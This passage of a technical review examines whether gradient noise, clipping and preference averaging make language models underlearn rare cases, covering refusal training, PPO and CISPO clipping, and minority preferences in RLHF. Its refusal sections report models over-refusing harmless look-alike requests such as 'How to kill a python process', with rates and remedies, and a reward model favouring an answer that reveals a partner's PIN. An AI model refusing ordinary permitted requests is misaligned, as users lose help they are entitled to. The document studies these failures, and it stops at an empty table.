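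*To Clip or Not to Clip* (Marshall, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes clipping in SGD without added noise, for single-pass linear regression with one example per step. Clipping multiplies the average step by a factor μ and the mean squared gradient by a factor ν, both at most 1. When SGD with clipping and SGD without it each use their best learning rate, clipping speeds up learning if μ²/ν is greater than 1. This never happens when the errors in the labels are normally distributed, but it can when a few errors are very large.

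In their model, those large errors contain nothing worth learning, but a valid, atypical example can produce an equally large gradient. If a chatbot has wrongly learned to answer a disguised request for poison, the example that would correct it may look much like a mislabeled one. Clipping can then improve the average loss by suppressing the examples that matter for safety.

The noise in DP-SGD is also much larger than ordinary gradient noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's MNIST experiment used a network with 431,000 parameters, batches of 256, σ = 0.8 and C = 1, so the added noise had a typical length of 0.8 × √431,000 / 256, or about 2.05. The average of the clipped gradients can have a length of at most 1, and its ordinary sampling noise is typically no longer than 1/√256, or about 0.06. The added noise was therefore at least 30 times as long as the sampling noise.

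Adding noise without clipping lowered accuracy on the rare class only from 97% to 93%. This is mild evidence against the idea that ordinary gradient noise does serious harm, although added noise and ordinary gradient noise behave differently.

The most important difference is that privacy noise does not depend on the data. With a fixed clipping limit C, it is equally strong in every direction and at every parameter setting. It therefore cannot cause the drift toward low-noise regions, and it does not disappear when a network fits all its training examples. Experiments with DP-SGD can show that strong suppression harms atypical data, but not whether the noise in ordinary SGD causes that suppression.

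### Clipping unlikely tokens in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses another kind of clipping, which depends on the probability of a token instead of the length of a gradient. In PPO and GRPO, two popular algorithms, the model generates a batch of answers and then takes several steps on them. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer, and let A be the advantage, which measures how much better the answer was than expected. The objective for each token is

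min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ε is now the clipping range, often 0.2, and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) keeps r between the two limits. If the answer was good and r has risen above 1 + ε, the objective no longer depends on r. The token's reward gradient is then zero, as *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) notes.

Unlikely tokens reach this limit much sooner. A model calculates probabilities from a score for each token. If the score of a token with probability 1% rises by 0.3 and the others stay the same, its probability becomes 1.34%, so r is 1.34, which exceeds the limit and is clipped. The same rise in score takes a token from 90% to 92.4%, so r is only 1.03.

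*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a language model from the company MiniMax, describes this problem in practice. The researchers wanted the model to learn to check its own reasoning. Words that often begin such a check, such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", had low probabilities in the original model. Their ratios tended to rise sharply after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from later updates on the same answers. The researchers used each batch of answers for 16 rounds of updates, so clipping could exclude these words from most rounds. Raising the upper limit, as an algorithm called DAPO does, helped less in this setting.

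Their alternative, CISPO, limits the weight of a token's gradient without setting it to zero. The gradient for each token is proportional to

min(r, 1 + ε) × A × ∇log π

where π is the token's current probability and MiniMax tuned ε separately. Every token keeps contributing, but none can have an unlimited weight. In a test on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half as many training steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a later comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best long-run performance among recent algorithms for language models. These comparisons measure overall performance, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from unlikely tokens.

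According to *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), removing the limit altogether eliminates the bias from PPO's clipping, but large weights can then amplify the noise in the gradient. CISPO introduces a small bias to avoid this.

CISPO also still suppresses learning from tokens in rewarded answers that have become less likely during training. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) gives the example of such a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. PPO gives it a weight of 1/9, just when it most needs reinforcement. CISPO would give it the same weight, because MiniMax set no lower limit on the weights.

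If a chatbot almost never refuses a certain dangerous request, PPO's clipping could considerably delay its learning to refuse. Suppose the word that begins a refusal has a probability of 0.1%. If each batch of answers can raise this by at most 20%, it takes about 34 batches to reach 50%, and each of them must contain a rewarded refusal. The limit is not strict, because one large step can overshoot it and updates to other tokens can also raise the probability. The delay depends on how unlikely the refusal is rather than how rare the request is, so clipping would slow learning just as much for a common request that the model usually answers, and would hardly matter for a rare one that it already refuses.

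## Refusals in unusual cases: what safety-training results show

Developers usually teach a chatbot to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers. This works well for typical harmful requests but less well for unusual ones. Experiments suggest several causes, including training data that lacks certain kinds of examples, examples that conflict with each other, and badly chosen training answers, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of gradient noise.

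### How many safety examples a model needs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned three language models on each mixture. Without safety examples, one model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced the harm substantially. But with 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless requests with alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

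A hundred safety examples made up 0.5% of the data, so about half of the batches of 128 contained none. The model still learned something about refusing ordinary harmful requests, despite the low frequency and gradient noise.

Even if a model learns to refuse harmful requests in general, noise could still keep it from learning to refuse a rare kind. Suppose that five of 500 safety examples are disguised requests, like the poison recipe written as a catalogue entry. Suppose also that, along the directions that matter, the gradients of other examples are typically as large as those of the safety examples and average to zero. By the earlier signal-to-noise formula, the 500 safety examples push the parameters about seven times as far as the noise does over four epochs, but the five disguised requests push them only 7% as far as the noise does. This estimate overstates the problem, because shuffling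 makes much of the noise cancel over each epoch.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that refusals transfer imperfectly between forms of request. Models trained to refuse questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", still complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions. Replacing half of the questions with instructions made the models safer. This is consistent with the models having seen too few harmful requests phrased as instructions, since the researchers improved safety without reducing gradient noise.

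A more controlled experiment from October 2026 varied only the amount of general data. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, fine-tuned a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with harmless requests, and enough general data to make up 10% to 60% of the mixture. The table shows results for five of the six mixtures:

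| General data | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Refusals fell from 76% to 34% of the data across these mixtures, but the model refused nearly as many harmful requests. As with backdoors in pretraining, the number of examples seems to have mattered more than their share. False refusals fell sharply as the model saw more requests it should answer. The increase from two to four at the end could easily be chance, because each row comes from a single training run. Refusals were common in every mixture, so the experiment cannot show what happens when they are rare.

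An earlier version of Menezes and colleagues' model wrongly refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. After the researchers added more helpful examples, including repeated examples about crises, false refusals fell from eight to four of 34, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 14 to 15 of 16. In a larger test, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. A lack of relevant examples is enough to explain the original failure without gradient noise.

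### Why more safety data does not always help

Fine-tuning a chatbot for an unrelated task, such as mathematics or translation, can weaken its refusals. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tried to prevent this by adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 in total. They fine-tuned three chatbots on seven tasks and drew the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, answered unsafely, averaged over the tasks:

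| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random examples | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals balanced across types of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusals chosen to fill the model's gaps | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Training on random examples from BeaverTails made the model much less safe than training on no safety examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low-quality examples in the collection, so the main problem was bad training answers. Most of the improvement from 59.2% to 13.7% probably came from selecting only actual refusals, since the balanced selection was also limited to refusals and reached 27.9%.

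To fill the model's gaps, Zhang and colleagues compared its internal response to each reference refusal with its response to the answer it would have given itself, and chose the examples where the two differed most. A simpler experiment supports this approach. They divided harmful requests into those a chatbot already refused and those it answered, then paired all of them with the same refusal sentence. Training on the requests it had answered made all three chatbots safer than training on those it had refused.

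Low average gradients can explain this. A request that the model already refuses 99% of the time pushes it toward refusal only about a hundredth as hard as a request it refuses 1% of the time. A large safety data set can therefore contribute little if it mostly repeats cases the model already handles, and a larger batch would not change this.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the ratio of safety data while fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A small amount of data from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced unsafe answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. The researchers suspect that the examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to those. With BeaverTails, a larger share of safety data made the model less safe. Safer models generally refused harmless requests more often.

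Training on more varied examples can help a model handle unusual requests, even when the number of examples stays the same. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable topics, such as biological weapons. They selected 1,200 harmful requests that together activated as many safety-related features as possible for their length. Training on these requests instead of a random selection from the same collection reduced unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests from 24.3% to 17.3% on one test and from 19.7% to 10.0% on another.

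This is some of the best evidence that models handle unusual requests badly because their training data leave out relevant cases. It is also some evidence against the noise explanation, because a more varied set of requests probably produces more gradient noise, yet the model did better on disguised requests. That evidence is only indirect, since Li and colleagues did not measure gradient variance.

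More examples can also reduce these failures. WildJailbreak contains 262,000 examples, including many disguised requests. When Li and colleagues trained on all of them instead of a random 2,400, unsafe answers to disguised requests fell from 32% to 23% on one test and from 33% to 15% on the other. The model had therefore underlearned some of these cases when it had fewer examples. But the larger run also had many more training steps, so we can't tell whether the extra examples or the extra steps made the difference.

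### When similar wording needs opposite answers

A harmless request can share nearly all its words with a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Training a model more strongly to refuse questions about killing can make it refuse this one too.

A small calculation shows how this happens without gradient noise. Suppose a model adds up one weight for each word in a request and refuses if the total is positive. A harmful request and a harmless one share nine words and differ in the tenth. All weights start at zero, and 90% of the training examples are copies of the harmful request.

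After one full-batch step, each shared word has a weight proportional to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the word found only in the harmless request has a weight proportional to −0.1. The harmless request scores 9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 7.1, so the model refuses it. If the two requests are equally common, the updates to the shared words' weights cancel. The harmful request then scores 0.5 and the harmless one −0.5, so the model refuses only the harmful one. With the 90–10 split, further training would eventually separate the two requests, but a short fine-tuning run might end before that happens.

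The same calculation applies in reverse when a dangerous request appears among harmless catalogue entries. If 90% of the examples are harmless, the model initially answers both kinds of request. Balancing the examples solves this toy problem in one step, but removing gradient noise has no effect.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the similar effect that they found in Llama 2. Let ḡ be the average gradient from harmful requests. For a harmless look-alike, let g_refuse and g_help be the gradients for training the model to refuse it or to help with it. A small training step on the harmful requests, with learning rate η, changes the log-probability of refusing the look-alike relative to helping with it by about

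η × ḡ · (g_refuse − g_help)

Because ḡ was similar to both gradients but more similar to g_refuse, this change can favor refusal even if both responses become more likely.

To reduce this effect, Chen and colleagues removed the part of each look-alike's gradient that lay along the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful requests. They trained on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. On the hardest test of false refusals, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 helped with 66% of harmless requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 72% with the modified gradients. Adding a loss that separated the model's internal representations of harmful requests and look-alikes raised this to 77%. Safety stayed about the same. The improvement supports the conflict explanation, although many false refusals remained.

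Chen and colleagues also found that gradients from look-alikes were more scattered than those from harmful requests. Scattered gradients add up less effectively, and noise could obscure them more easily. Conflict and noise may therefore both affect the look-alikes, but the experiment changed only the gradient directions, so it cannot show how much noise contributed.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of including look-alikes by training Llama 3.1 on three sets of 2,400 examples:

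| Training examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless look-alikes halved false refusals and raised unsafe answers by only about two percentage points. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports the same approach, reporting that harmless training requests built from the innocent parts of harmful ones prevented false refusals much better than general instructions did.

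### Refusal statements and surface cues

The form of a refusal can also determine what a model learns from it. *Refuse without Refusal* reports an experiment with 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. The researchers split each refusal into a standard statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a reason, such as the danger or illegality of the request. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on different versions of the answers and tested them on harmless requests that looked harmful:

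| Training answer to harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reason | 39% |
| Reason, then refusal statement | 60% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% |
| Reason only | 71% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% |

All these versions complied with only 2–6% of direct harmful requests. They also used the same number of safety examples, so the differences came from the training answers. The "Thank you for asking!" version is especially informative because the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening seems to encourage the model to link superficial features of a request to a standard response. Using 15 different refusal statements before the reasons raised compliance with look-alikes from 39% to 55%, which fits this explanation.

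Another experiment tested whether models link refusals to particular words. About 51 of the 256 requests contained a chosen word, and the researchers added refusal statements only to the answers to those requests. The other answers gave reasons alone. Compliance with harmless requests containing the chosen word fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal". The effect was less clear for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36% but also fell to 42% when the statements accompanied other words. Each test used only 50 requests, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

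Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a similar shortcut in safety classifiers. The classifiers learned to associate refusal wording with harmless content because their training data contained almost no harmful answers worded that way.

Of the results here, reliance on surface cues would fit the noise theory best. If hundreds of answers begin with the same words, their gradients for that opening agree closely, while the gradients for learning the exceptions vary more. A preference for low-noise solutions could therefore favor relying on surface cues. But the repeated opening also produces a large average gradient, so a model trained on full batches should learn it quickly too. Only an experiment that varied the noise could distinguish these explanations.

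Models refuse some harmless requests even though they have already learned enough to answer them. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted existing chatbots to reason about a request before answering it. This raised compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 52% to 68% for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 84% to 94% for a Llama 2 model of the same size. The prompt did not change the models' parameters, so they must already have learned enough to handle these additional requests.

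Si and colleagues then added such reasoning before the refusals in 200 safety training examples out of 2,000. When GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's compliance with look-alikes rose from 64% to 96%. The model still complied with at most 1% of harmful requests on both safety tests. This is strong evidence that an ordinary refusal can be a poor training answer even when refusing is correct.

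### Choosing a better target

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model either to refuse or to comply fully is a mistake for many ambiguous requests. They describe two requests for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutral one but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Training on apparent intent encourages this behavior because it makes the correct response depend on the request's wording.

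Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead. It gives each answer a reward of

helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing if its safety score is zero, however useful it is. A bare refusal earns little because it is unhelpful, while a safe overview or a refusal with useful alternatives can earn more.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training in models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completion made answers to ambiguous requests safer and more helpful. Human reviewers also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained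 model's in 30%. However, automatic grading found that safe completion was slightly less safe on clearly malicious requests about illegal activity.

These results fit a badly chosen target better than a shortage of data, since both models received the same amount of safety training. Ambiguous requests are often atypical but not necessarily rare, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of frequency. A graded reward might also help reinforcement learning when refusals are rare, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this. A chatbot that almost never refuses a request could still receive some reward for a safer answer, which would provide more training signal than an occasional refusal.

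Menezes and colleagues had a different problem with their training target. Before they trained on refusals directly, they tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. In one attempt, DPO reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO accuracy measures whether the refusal has become more likely, relative to the harmful answer, than it was before training. If a refusal goes from a billion times less likely than a harmful answer to a million times less likely, that counts as a success, but the model will still comply. Gradient noise cannot explain this failure, because the model met the training objective almost perfectly.

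### The missing test of gradient noise

No published study appears to vary gradient noise separately from other training conditions and measure refusals of rare kinds of request. The closest is *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which varied batch size and found no consistent trend in harmfulness, but it measured only overall harmfulness.

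Zhang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold weakened refusals in all three chatbots on most tasks. A higher learning rate increases the effect of gradient noise, but it also moves the parameters farther from the original, safer model, and that movement alone could explain the result.

A better test would be for researchers to fine-tune the same model at several batch sizes, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and count refusals separately for each rare kind of request. They would need enough fresh examples to avoid repeating them more often at larger batch sizes. The Manacá experiment used 16 harmful test requests, but reliably distinguishing a refusal rate of 80% from one of 90% would take about 200 requests of each kind. It would also take several training runs at each batch size to average out the effects of data order.

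## Minority preferences: averaging versus noise

When the people who compare a chatbot's answers disagree, the standard training method averages their choices and often exaggerates the majority's preference. Minority preferences can therefore be underrepresented even without gradient noise.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its first stage trains a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

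1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Developers fit the scores by minimizing a loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each of the raters' choices. If 80% of raters choose A, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is 0.8, which makes the gap d equal to ln 4, or about 1.39.

The second stage trains the language model to maximize

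average score − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference is usually the language model as it was before this stage, and the penalty keeps training from exploiting flaws in the reward model. With perfect optimization, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(score/β). The odds of A against B are then

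reference odds × e^(d/β)

For an 80% majority, this gives:

| Penalty β | Odds of A from an even start | Odds of A if the reference favors A by 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 144 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about 1 million to 1 | about 9 million to 1 |

The calculation uses exact averages, so larger batches would only bring a real model closer to these numbers. Without any penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%. DPO, which skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons, has the same optimum.

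### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for a trained model almost completely ignoring minority preferences. They show that this can happen even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, because the trained model inherits the reference model's bias. That bias can favor either the majority or the minority. If 80% of raters prefer A but the reference model favors B by 99 to 1, the trained model will still favor B by about 25 to 1.

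Xiao and colleagues tested how uneven reference models are in practice by sampling pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one answer in a pair a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token makes a text less probable. The measurement may exaggerate the problem, because it compares two exact wordings and a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways.

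Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the best solution proportional to e^score and so preserves the 4-to-1 split. They apply the bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, since it would otherwise encourage gibberish. This reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. One drawback was that, in a setting with β = 0.1, the average answer from Llama 2 grew from 131 tokens to as many as 256.

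Preserving the split does not necessarily serve users better. If 80% of users prefer A and 20% prefer B, a model that gives A to a random 80% of them and B to the rest gives 68% the answer they prefer (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always gives A does so for 80%. Random variation gives each user in the minority a one-in-five chance of getting B, but the model can satisfy everyone only if it knows which answer each user prefers.

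### Reward models that side with the majority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested averaging by changing the relative size of two groups of users, whose choices they simulated with GPT-4. They trained one reward model on each mixture and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
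|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had occurred by the 2-to-1 mixture, in which the minority still supplied a third of the data. This fits averaging much better than noise or low frequency. Once one group is larger, the best single score favors the larger group's choice wherever the two groups conflict, and increasing that group's share further only widens the gap.

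Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, found a similar problem when no group was in the majority. Their 60 simulated raters belonged to three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model trained on all their comparisons predicted 46.9% of choices correctly overall, 56.2% for the best-served group and about 40% for each of the other two. The researchers then sorted the data into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, even though the clusters only roughly matched the true groups.

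The reward model was a logistic regression, which standard methods can fit almost exactly, so gradient noise is unlikely to have caused the failure. But the experiment had only 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a language model on the resulting rewards. They describe the setting as noise-free, although the simulated raters followed their group's preference only 80–85% of the time.

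Forced choices can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians rated answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed.

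The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each rating had been independent and random with that probability of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more winners. The study does show that a comparison can mark one answer as the loser even when raters would have been happy with either.

### Replacing scores with a game

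A reward model has to put all answers on one scale, so it can't represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores by having two language models compete to produce the answers people prefer. In the cyclic example, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties or a penalty for leaving the reference model, the game preserves a mixture only if no answer beats every other by a majority. If there are two answers and 80% of people prefer A, the model always gives A. More generally, the model gives only one answer, as it does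 under RLHF, whenever preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Liu and colleagues argue that an outright winner is unlikely when there are many possible answers. They assume that each answer has a fixed weight and that raters rank the answers at random, tending to place those with more weight higher. For three raters, the chance of an outright winner then falls roughly with the square root of the number of answers. But they hold the number of raters fixed. With a fixed set of answers and enough raters, the random differences average out, and the answer with the highest weight beats all the others.

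A mixture may also exclude the answer a minority wants, even when it includes several popular ones. Suppose 80% of people have cyclic preferences among A, B and C but all rank D last, while the other 20% rank D first and are evenly divided on the rest. D loses to each of the other answers by 80 to 20, so it never appears in the equilibrium.

### What is left for noise to explain

Gradient noise can harm users with minority preferences only if the prompt contains some sign of what the user wants. Otherwise, the reward model can do no better than average everyone's preferences. For example, a patient asking about a grave diagnosis might mention wanting plain facts. The network could then learn to treat such prompts differently, but it might learn this poorly because they are rare.

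Suppose that 90% of raters choose reassurance on ordinary prompts, but 90% choose the prognosis on prompts with this cue. Let the reward gap in favor of reassurance be a on ordinary prompts and a + m on prompts with the cue. The best fit is a = 2.2 and m = −4.4. Full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 learns a quickly, so the reward model at first favors reassurance on both kinds of prompt. The gradient for m is at most 0.8 times the share of prompts that contain the cue. If that share is one in a thousand, the model needs about 3,600 steps to stop favoring reassurance on those prompts. This delay comes entirely from the cue's low frequency, as in the experiments on heavy-tailed class imbalance.

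Disagreement among raters adds gradient noise that persists as the fit improves. On an ordinary prompt, the best prediction is a 0.9 probability that a rater chooses reassurance, so each choice of reassurance produces a gradient of size 0.1, and each choice of the prognosis produces one of size 0.9 in the opposite direction. These gradients average to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reward model cannot eliminate them without memorizing individual raters' choices.

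In the worst case, all this noise lies in the direction needed to learn the cue. By the earlier signal-to-noise formula, the push from the rare prompts would then match the accumulated noise after about 140,000 comparisons, including 140 with the cue. With the roughly 45,000 comparisons Xiao and colleagues used to train their reward models, the push would be just over half as large as the noise. Larger batches would not help much, because shuffling already cancels most of the sampling noise over an epoch. The remaining noise comes from chance patterns in a limited number of labels, which only more data can average out.

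Some real failures involve groups that a model could recognize from the prompt. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons in mainstream American English and on automatic translations of them into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Average accuracy was four percentage points lower on the translations, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the same question omitted "is", as African American Language often does.

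Averaging opposite preferences cannot easily explain this, because the better answer should be the same in both dialects. Plausible causes are too few examples in the dialect, biased raters and unnatural translations. The translations probably also contributed to a second result, in which all 17 models scored mainstream English higher than the translated text. On pairs that included texts written by speakers of the dialect, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. Mire and colleagues did not test whether gradient noise contributed.

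Another experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues could involve some underlearning. In a simulation with movie reviews, 80% of raters wanted positive reviews and were indifferent to length, while 20% wanted short reviews and were indifferent to sentiment. GPT-2, a small language model, learned to write very positive reviews but not to keep them short. Averaging should not have eliminated the preference for brevity, because 60% of raters (half of the majority and all of the minority) would choose the shorter of two equally positive reviews. The best-fitting reward model would therefore still score the shorter review higher, by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Perhaps the reward model underlearned this weaker signal, or perhaps longer reviews received higher rewards because they sounded more positive.

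### When a minority looks like a mistake

Raters make mistakes, so researchers have developed training methods that ignore labels they consider unreliable. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, count ambiguous comparisons as noise as well as incorrect ones. Their method assumes that a share ε of the labels has flipped at random. For each comparison, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

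[(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

and puts ε between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real data. If the flips really are random, the correction recovers the loss on the true labels. But if a share q of raters sincerely prefers the less popular answer, the effective weight on their choice becomes

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the minority counts as 12.5% instead of 20%. With ε = 0.2, its weight is zero. If ε is larger than q, the weight is negative, so training pushes the model away from what the minority chose.

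Other methods use the loss to identify mistakes. *ROPO* (2024) weakens the gradients of uncertain comparisons and discards those with high loss, then generates new data to replace some of the lost information. In the earlier 95–5 example, the loss is 3.0 on the minority's choices but only 0.05 on the majority's, so a filter based on loss would remove the minority's choices first.

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats "valid but niche preferences" and labeling errors alike. Its method for image generators, Adaptive-DPO, gives a comparison less weight if saved versions of the model keep disagreeing with the label and their predictions vary a lot. Comparisons from a rare group that the model learns late could easily meet both conditions. Ganesh and colleagues found that predictions fluctuated most for the smallest group in their census data, so a method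 like this could stop a model from ever learning what it would otherwise have learned late.

Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with a test in which randomly reversing 20% of the labels removed about half of DPO's improvement to one image generator. Random reversals are a good model of careless mistakes, but people with unusual tastes tend to disagree consistently. Better average image quality therefore does not show that the method leaves them unharmed. In one of the paper's examples, seven of 25 people preferred the image that the other 18 rejected.

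Label smoothing, which *PORT* (2026) also lists in its survey of the field, is a method for noisy labels that doesn't discount minorities. It treats every label as slightly uncertain. With 10% smoothing, a 20% minority counts as 26%, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. This makes the model less confident about every preference, including those that nearly everyone shares.

To train a reward model for a cultural minority, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps only the comparisons in which the minority's label contradicts a general reward model. This focuses training on the group's distinctive preferences, but it also keeps labeling mistakes that contradict the general model. If the group truly differs on 10% of comparisons and 10% of all labels are wrong, half of the remaining comparisons are mislabeled.

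### Training for the worst-served group

If developers know which group each rater belongs to, they can include the group in the prompt and train for the group with the highest loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give each group a weight that grows as its losses accumulate, so later updates concentrate on the groups the model serves worst. (The method shares the abbreviation GRPO with an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.)

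In simulations where two groups differed only in size, weighting examples by the inverse of group size worked almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, size-based weights had no effect, while the robust method usually improved results for the worse-served group. The robust method sometimes overfitted, and in one set of experiments a version of it led to worse answer choices than ordinary training.

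Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, to predict the most popular survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served countries. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, with 712 examples, while China had the least, with 309, and was among the best served. The model was already worse at predicting answers from the two worst-served countries before preference training, so rarity in the preference data was not the main problem.

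Their convergence proof reveals a drawback that does involve gradient noise. The algorithm draws examples at their natural frequency and divides each update by its group's share of the data, so a rare group contributes occasional, very large steps. According to the bound, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. The method also needs group labels, may lower average performance, and helps little when groups are equal in size and difficulty.

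MaxMin-RLHF does not need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. It then trains one language model, always updating it to help the group whose average reward is currently lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the resulting answers with those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, according to GPT-4, for groups A and B in three data sets:

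| Training | First set, A / B | Second set, A / B | Third set, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
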